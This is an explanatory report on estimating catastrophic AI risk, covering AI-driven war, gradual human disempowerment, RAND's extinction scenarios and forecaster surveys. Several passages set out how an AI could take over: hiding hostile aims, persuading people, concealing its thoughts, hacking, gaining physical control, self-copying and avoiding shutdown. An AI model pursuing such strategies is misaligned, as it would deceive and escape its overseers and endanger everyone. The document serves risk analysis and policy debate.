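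An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Military AI would speed up combat and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Some governments might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capability is also harder to measure than the number of missiles a country has, so leaders could misjudge each other's strength and both sides might expect to win.

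The most dangerous motive for war is fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If one country seemed months away from an AI that could find its rival's submarines or shoot down all its rival's missiles, the rival might attack while it still could. This fear could cause a war even if it were mistaken. An AI race would also raise the stakes over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status already strains relations between China and the United States.

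Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks or strikes on data centres might not stop a rival's programme, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues answer that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a visible intelligence explosion would make a similar gamble more likely. Officials' disbelief also gives less protection as AI improves.

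Some people see misalignment as a reason to race. Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would give the country time to slow down and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States finished, and that an American government might not spend its lead on safety. A monopoly could also help a dictator at home, the danger Forethought describes.

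Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence. The United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed some exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. But if American leaders keep saying there is a race, China may feel compelled to join one. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

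An estimate for this pathway has to combine the chance that a race causes a war with the much more uncertain chance that the survivors could not rebuild.

### Estimating a risk that has no single event

Gradual disempowerment may not have a clear date, unlike a coup or a war. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintentional process with many agents and no single defining event. A chain of conditional probabilities like Carlsmith's fits this process poorly because there may be no trillion-dollar failure. Forecasters could instead estimate the chance that a condition will hold by a given date, for instance that by 2100 people will have permanently lost influence over the most important decisions.

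They would need a way to recognise that condition. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. For culture, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index with four parts: how much popular content people create, how much of its selection they control, how much they interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. The index is a weighted average:

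index = w<sub>1</sub> × production + w<sub>2</sub> × selection + w<sub>3</sub> × participation + w<sub>4</sub> × diversity

Each jurisdiction would choose its own weights, which add up to 1. Suppose the four scores are 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, with selection scoring 0.2. With equal weights the index is 0.6, but if selection gets a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it is 0.36. Two countries with identical cultures could therefore report very different levels of human influence. The index is better suited to tracking changes in one country with fixed weights than to comparing countries.

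Other researchers look for early signs in how people use chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real conversations and suggests how it could spread. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Those teams could displace people who work without AI even if their work fits human values less well, as long as it is cheaper or better in other ways. A person would remain involved at every stage, so a count of jobs lost to AI would miss the change.

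None of these measures shows whether a loss of human influence is permanent. Kulveit and colleagues list identifying the tipping points after which people could not recover their influence as an open research question. Without knowing those points, an assessor can't convert a falling index into a probability of catastrophe.

The few numerical estimates are personal judgements and don't come from models that others could test. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. Critch placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040 and thought the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. In his scenario, the process would begin with industries that could sustain an economy without humans, and people might then die from pollution, a shortage of resources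 or war. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* considers a different outcome, in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI, and guesses that it is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

These pathways also change how much an assessor can expect from alignment. The total risk, given that people build advanced AI, is

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned) + P(aligned) × P(catastrophe | aligned)

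Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is misaligned, a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is, and a 5% chance of catastrophe from coups, war or gradual disempowerment if it isn't. The total risk of catastrophe is then 14%. Halving the chance of misalignment would cut the total to 9.5%, and eliminating misalignment would still leave 5%. An assessment that covered only misaligned AI would put the risk at 10%, 5% and zero in the same three cases.

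## Could AI kill everyone? RAND's study of extinction scenarios

Carlsmith and the AI Futures Project concentrated on whether AI systems would turn against people and whether people could stop them. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, instead supposed that an AI was trying to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed. RAND released their study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025.

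In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the RAND team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One convincing scenario would refute it. The team looked for one involving nuclear war, disease or climate change, which people often regard as existential threats. It counted only the death of the whole species, not the collapse of civilisation.

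In symbols, the risk of deliberate extinction is

P(AI causes extinction) = P(AI tries) × P(AI succeeds | AI tries)

The RAND team studied only the second factor, and asked whether success was possible rather than how likely it was. They gave no percentage because they doubted that forecasts of extinction were much use to policymakers. If the second factor were zero, the first would not matter. The second is also easier to study, because people can count nuclear warheads and measure how much a gas warms the planet, but they can't inspect the goals of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

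### From most people to everyone

Killing nearly everyone is much easier than killing everyone. A disease that killed 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 82 million alive. One that killed 99.99% would leave 820,000, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,200. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to miss the threat or respond too late.

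Suppose a catastrophe leaves 1,000 isolated communities, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is about one in 23,000. The chance is far higher if one cause threatens them all, such as a change in the global climate or an adversary that searches for survivors. An AI trying to kill people could search for those in hiding, which a natural plague can't do.

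### Three scenarios, three verdicts

The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone because people are too dispersed. The resulting nuclear winter would probably not kill all the survivors, since the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The team did take seriously the possibility that AI could help start a nuclear war, for example by deceiving leaders.

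A study in the medical journal *The Lancet*, however, named nuclear war and malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century, though unlikely ones, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

RAND found engineered disease harder to dismiss. Vermeer calls it a plausible extinction threat. In the RAND report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team is more cautious. They could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario but "cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. An AI would then have to reach them while the society that supplied its electricity was falling apart.

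The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team thought faster ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles if necessary. But industry can also make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that deliberately releasing enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat" that could falsify their hypothesis. However, they were unsure what AI would contribute, and someone would have to produce the gases on a large scale without being noticed or stopped.

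A headline saying that AI is unlikely to kill everyone would therefore make the results sound too reassuring. The team ruled out one scenario, left one open and found that a third could cause extinction, with or without AI. They also accepted that a capable adversary might combine methods, in which case no single method would have to kill everyone. The hypothesis concerned only a "conclusive" threat, so the study could fail to refute it even if the danger were serious.

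### What an AI would need

The RAND team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction in any of these ways: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, since developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen it scheme and deceive.

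The four requirements are also indicators to watch. An objective is the hardest to observe, because an AI with hostile aims would have a reason to hide them. Control of physical systems is easier to observe, since governments can track which weapons, laboratories and chemical plants an AI can operate without a person's approval. A separate RAND paper warns that millions of robots might be only "a software update away" from giving a hostile AI a body, but adds that existing good practice for securing them could reduce the danger.

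The most informative indicator may be whether AI could keep running without people. An AI that killed everyone today would lose its power supply and the workers who repair its data centres. That would change if robots could run power stations, mines and chip factories without human help. Such a robot economy would be hard to hide, but people might willingly build it to get rich. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills people only after they have helped it build one.

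Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, sees fewer obstacles. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay from October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He argues that it would need just four types of skill, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises as hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents.

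| RAND's requirements | Irving's skills |
|---|---|
| Objective of causing extinction | None; he discusses motives separately |
| Control of key physical systems | Hacking, which gives access to computers |
| Persuading people and avoiding detection | Persuasion; concealing thoughts |
| Operating without human maintainers | None |
| None; a capable planner is assumed | Planning and coordination between agents |

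Both lists include persuasion and concealment. They differ mainly in that all of Irving's items are mental skills, while two of RAND's depend on the physical world. Hacking might let an AI take over a factory's computers, but it can't make the factory run without workers. An AI with Irving's four skills could try to meet the rest of RAND's requirements by persuading or paying people to build what it needed. Irving's list is therefore closer to what an AI would need to begin an attempt, while RAND's is closer to what it would need to complete one.

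This affects how much warning people would get. Irving says AI companies deliberately train for abilities very close to his four skills, and that concealment is increasingly common in the most capable models. If those skills are enough, the decisive changes could happen inside data centres. If RAND's physical requirements also apply, an AI might have to wait years for robots and automated industry, unless it could speed up their construction. The delay would help only if people noticed the danger and still had the power to act.

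### What Irving's 50% means

Irving uses the figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, to convey that several basic disputes about AI remain unresolved. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course, and he thinks the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

Unresolved disputes do not by themselves imply a 50% chance of extinction, though, because the probability depends on how the disputes combine. This was also the crux of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Suppose there are three independent disputes, and the pessimists have a 50% chance of being right about each. The probability of extinction is 12.5% if they must be right about all three, but 87.5% if being right about any one is enough.

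Irving gave a more specific reason for worry in an interview Tom Reed recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. He expects a "phase shift" when AI surpasses the people who supervise it, and all the evidence that current safety methods work comes from models below that point. He recalled a DeepMind project, Sparrow, in which a model's good behaviour did not carry over to a new kind of task. The model had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when the team trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems.

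The story shows that such failures happen, but it concerns a model from around 2022, and Irving accepts that better models generalise better. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he also argues that developers might not get a second chance after a serious alignment failure, whereas they can try again when an attempt to make AI more capable fails. This argument supports caution across a wide range of probabilities, so it isn't a reason to prefer an estimate of 50% to one of, say, 10%.

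Vermeer and Irving also disagree about policy. Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development, arguing that people value the benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". Irving wants a pause and thinks people would lose less from it than they fear, since businesses have barely learned to use the models they already have. He concedes that stronger models would do more. The two could agree about the chance of extinction and still disagree about a pause, because they value the lost benefits differently.

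### Means nobody has thought of

The RAND team could analyse only methods they could imagine, and three researchers cannot predict the plans of something vastly cleverer than they are. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objects that a superintelligence need not limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

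The history of technology supports the objection. Someone studying in 1900 how a war might destroy a city in seconds would have had no reason to list nuclear fission, which physicists had not yet discovered. An analyst who gives unknown methods a probability of zero assumes that every dangerous technology is already known.

But the appeal to unknown methods puts no limit on the probability an analyst can assign to them. Suppose an analyst thinks a hostile superintelligence has a 5% chance of succeeding by known means, and a 20% chance of finding another way if those fail. The total is 24%, of which 19 percentage points come from methods that nobody can describe. Another analyst could replace the 20% with 1% or 90%, and no study of warheads or diseases would show who was right. Readers who commented on the Observatory's critique asked for one concrete counterexample, and its author replied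 that an AI in control of a population could get some people to kill the others. The critique doesn't show how an AI would gain that control.

An assessment of extinction risk that allows for unknown weapons but not unknown defences is biased towards pessimism. If a superintelligence could invent a new way to attack people, other advanced AI systems might find ways to protect them, assuming such systems existed and were on people's side.

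Any method of killing everyone would face some of the same obstacles. A new weapon would still have to reach people everywhere before they could respond, and the AI would have to survive its use. RAND's requirements for physical control and independence from people would therefore apply to many methods that the team never considered. The requirement for secrecy is less general, because an AI strong enough to defeat all resistance would not need it.

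Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic detection. These measures would be worthwhile even if no AI ever turned hostile, but they would do little against a method outside the three scenarios. He also supports research on AI safety, which could reduce the chance that an AI tries to cause human extinction.

### Outcomes short of extinction

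The more damaging criticism of the RAND study is that an AI could take control of the world without killing most people. The Existential Risk Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants.

The ratio understates what the conquest required, because a large army had already invaded and was ready to occupy the country. An AI would need a comparable way to enforce its demands. Still, conquerors seldom need to kill everyone they want to rule. Once an AI had secure control, it could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed it chose. The difficulty of killing eight billion people who are free to hide and fight back would then matter little.

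RAND's first requirement, intent, would also be much weaker if an AI already ran the planet. RAND concluded that extinction was implausible in its scenarios unless someone intended it, a finding that holds best for an AI acting against a working civilisation. But humans have wiped out many species just by clearing the land they lived on. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI could similarly wipe out humans by converting farmland into computers, without having extinction as a goal.

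Collapse can lead to extinction more slowly. The RAND team acknowledged that a viable group of survivors might still face a high risk of extinction, since they would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Suppose the survivors have a 0.1% chance of dying out each year until they rebuild. Their risk of extinction is about 10% if rebuilding takes a century, and 63% if it takes a thousand years. A study that counts only immediate deaths would classify both cases as survival.

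RAND's other work uses broader measures of severity. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed global catastrophic risk and separated events that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide from those that could cause extinction. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats a failure of human oversight as an emergency in its own right. Moon has since worked with his colleague Benjamin Boudreaux on a model of how AI could gradually erode people's ability to make their own decisions, according to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026).

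The choice of threshold could change the estimated risk a great deal. The RAND team would not have counted a permanent collapse or takeover as a success for their hypothetical AI if anyone survived. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) compared the arrival of superhuman AI with sets of past events it might resemble. This rough exercise put the expected share of the world under AI control far above the chance of human extinction, with the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, in between.

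## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on extinction risk

The RAND team declined to estimate the probability of extinction, but many others have done so in surveys, forecasting tournaments, interviews and social media posts. Their estimates range from less than one in a million to 95%, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because the estimates come from different groups answering different questions.

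### Five per cent, from 2,778 researchers

In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, in what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

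The researchers disagreed widely, so the median of 5% is a poor summary of their views. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the answers of the 1,321 people who received the most general version of the question. Their mean answer was 16.2%, more than three times the median, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A substantial minority gave answers far above 5%.

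The 5% figure covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it isn't a probability of extinction alone. Lead author Katja Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey that it isn't clear how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

### How wording moves the answer

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. The first covered catastrophe from future AI advances in general, the second only catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI, and the third only the next 100 years. The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively. The median for loss of control was twice the general one, even though the second and third versions each cover part of the first and should therefore have probabilities no higher.

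Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake about Poland and the Soviet Union, because naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. But the doubling may exaggerate the change in opinion, since people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from one popular answer to the next.

Forecasts of dates were even more sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every occupation. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks.

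The answer format may affect estimates the most. In an experiment alongside a forecasting tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some members of the public examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". These respondents gave probabilities nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. If that effect is general, many people who write "5%" mean something like "unlikely".

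AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its survey. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to write a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable AI, and had more time to get used to small probabilities, gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the experiment with AI researchers, which would be inexpensive.

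When a different survey asked AI researchers, in an open-ended question, what worried them most about AI, only 3% prioritised existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a person can believe in a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something that is already happening. But a survey that asks about extinction doesn't measure how often researchers think about it unprompted.

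### Who answers, and who doesn't

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not take part. Suppose half of those who took part put the risk at 5% or more, but only a third of those who did not take part would have done so. Then 36% of all the researchers contacted would hold that view, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the AI Impacts survey and declined to take part because many questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior researchers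 and people keen to be heard, and she objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

Grace's defence against the charge of selection bias is fairly strong. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to answer, so most had no reason to expect questions about extinction. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it. The best evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI can't account for the overall median. Measurable biases ran in both directions. Women were less likely to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, while people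 who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to take part but gave higher risks.

None of this fully covers the roughly 15% of people who, like Dietterich, opened the questions and then left. Non-response could plausibly have raised the median by a few percentage points, but the bias would have to be very strong to produce a median of 5% if the typical researcher put the risk at one in a million. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey and nobody asked them to work through a pathway as Carlsmith did. Grace herself says the forecasts are rough and often inconsistent. The survey does, however, refute the claim that hardly anyone who works on AI takes the danger seriously.

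### A tournament that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, giving participants months rather than minutes to make their forecasts. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams, wrote out their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2023 in *Forecasting Existential Risks*.

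The tournament's question about AI was stricter than the one AI Impacts asked, because it covered only extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and not disempowerment. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity, the experts gave 12% and the superforecasters about 2%.

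Again, the medians don't show most of the disagreement. When seven people who answered exactly zero are left out, the middle 90% of forecasts for extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%. The two groups barely moved closer together over months of argument, even though participants were rewarded for persuading others.

The superforecasters had earned their good records on questions that resolved within a year or so. The experts knew more about AI, but people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Neither group had a record on questions like this one, so the organisers could not say which group to believe.

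In 2025, however, the Institute was able to check the short-range forecasts, and it found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the experts 24.6%.

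The follow-up gives little support for the idea that the experts were also closer to the truth about extinction. Participants who did better on the short-range questions as a whole were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than those who did worse. Skill at predicting benchmark scores may be irrelevant to predicting what a superintelligence would do.

Faster progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimate somewhat, because AI that arrives sooner has more time to cause a catastrophe before 2100. The increase might be small, since the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument thought a catastrophe very unlikely even though they expected dangerous kinds of AI to be possible by 2070.

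### Paying people to find out why they disagree

Months of argument among 169 people had not resolved their disagreement, so in 2023 the Institute tried a smaller group with a narrower task. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. It paid them to spend eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the roots of their disagreement. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

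At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, almost the same as at the start. The worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%. Participants could explain the other side's arguments, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

The organisers then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. The best near-term crux they found was whether independent evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on the participants' own figures, learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one of the twenty percentage points.

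The groups' forecasts were much closer over the next 1,000 years, with the sceptics putting the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected slow change that would give people time to respond, and thought that anyone who predicted a catastrophe within decades had the burden of proof. The worried group saw losing out to more capable agents as the natural result of building them.

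This gives less reason to hope that better explanations will bring agreement. Ignorance may matter more among researchers who have never studied the subject. In another survey, only 21% of AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. But people who were already worried would also be more likely to seek these ideas out. The sceptics in the paid study also stayed sceptical despite knowing them well.

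The study had just 22 participants, chosen for their opposing views, and took place before most of the recent progress in AI. Repeating it would show whether the sceptics still expect slow change.

### Opinion in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project is a panel that answers new questions every few months. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. They gave estimates for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and for one where it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

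| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Like Ord, forecasters on both sides attributed this to governments and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed mainly about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective action before one reached such a scale.

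Combining the table's figures into a single probability requires an estimate of how likely each world is. For example, if rapid progress had a 40% chance and slow progress 60%, the figure for 2100 would be 5.2%. These are probabilities of catastrophe, not extinction. Extinction within five years would count as such a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster would give it the same probability or a lower one, possibly much lower.

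The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the other groups about a smaller disaster. They put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. As with Carlsmith's premises, superforecasters do not seem to regard AI as safe, but they mostly doubt that a disaster would cause human extinction.

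People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of an upcoming summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety polled the attendees, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be published. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

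The question did not mention AI, so the 25% includes other causes. It also did not define "disempowerment". One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. The respondent added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

A bigger reservation is that people who think the risk is negligible are unlikely to become leaders in this field. Commenters also complained that the organisers had invited people largely from one intellectual circle and had sent them memos arguing for particular priorities. The poll is good evidence of what that circle believes. Within it, people who expected AGI later tended to give lower risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

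| Group | Outcome | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | No date | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) |
| Existential-risk and AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

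No two of these groups answered the same question, so the rows don't show whether opinion has changed since 2022. The closest comparison is between the 12% that the tournament's experts gave for an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity and the 2026 panel's 2% or 10%. The lower 2026 figures are more likely to come from a difference between the two samples than from experts becoming less worried during four years of very fast progress.

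In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could want that because of extinction risk, unemployment, cyberattacks or concentrated power, so the result doesn't correspond to any particular probability of extinction.

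### What researchers say about automating their own work

Interviews can reveal the reasoning behind a percentage estimate. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

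Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same route, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. One professor expected that people would by then be the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them.

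Company researchers took an explosive acceleration more seriously than academics did. Company researchers see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does, which is a reason to give their view more weight. But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join such companies, and their employers gain from the belief. The interviews covered eleven people in one group and nine in the other, too few to separate these explanations for the difference.

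Participants most often worried about concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Of the 20 people with a clear view on whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy pointed to competitors and to scarce computing power, which a company could use for its own research instead of customers. Those who expected a release thought companies would need the revenue. Nearly all the participants favoured measures to make AI development more transparent, but they were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if AI crossed them.

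The 20 out of 25 is not a representative measure of opinion in the profession. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who thought the topic was unrealistic would have had little reason to accept.

### The named estimates of September 2026

Individual estimates of extinction risk reached a far larger audience when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and gave an estimate of his own. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed it alongside older estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Jerusalem Post's *AI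 researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported another from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the highest of these estimates, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, but reports it second-hand.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | Extinction | Within ten years |
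| Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | – |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | – |
| Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | – |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | – |
| Williams (reported) | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Amodei's 25% might include outcomes that the other estimates in the table leave out. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years and Williams's 70% covers three, so their annual risks are proportionally even further apart than the totals. If the risk is the same each year, Hubinger's estimate is about 1% a year and Williams's is about 33%. Unlike Hubinger, Williams also assumes that governments and companies do nothing.

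Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, gave no percentage. He sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). His statement is vaguer about likelihood than most entries in the table but clearer about the outcome and timing.

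Such figures also change when people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's number sounds scientific but isn't based on data. She correctly quotes him as saying "within the next decade", but then gives his deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

Ten per cent comes up so often that it may have become a default answer. According to Axios, people at AI companies use it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Irving uses his 50% in much the same way. AI systems have also learned to give the 10% answer. When Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models in November 2026, the median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause.

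The 241 models' answers are not independent evidence. The models probably repeat an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave somewhat higher figures, and Kauk leaves open whether this reflects any insight into their own abilities. The more immediate problem is that someone who asks a chatbot about the risk will hear of a consensus that human experts don't have.

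### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think governments should ignore all these figures. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past frequencies, as insurers do, but there are no past superintelligences to count. The second is to calculate it from theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI catastrophe. The third is personal judgement, and they regard judgements on this question as feelings expressed as numbers.

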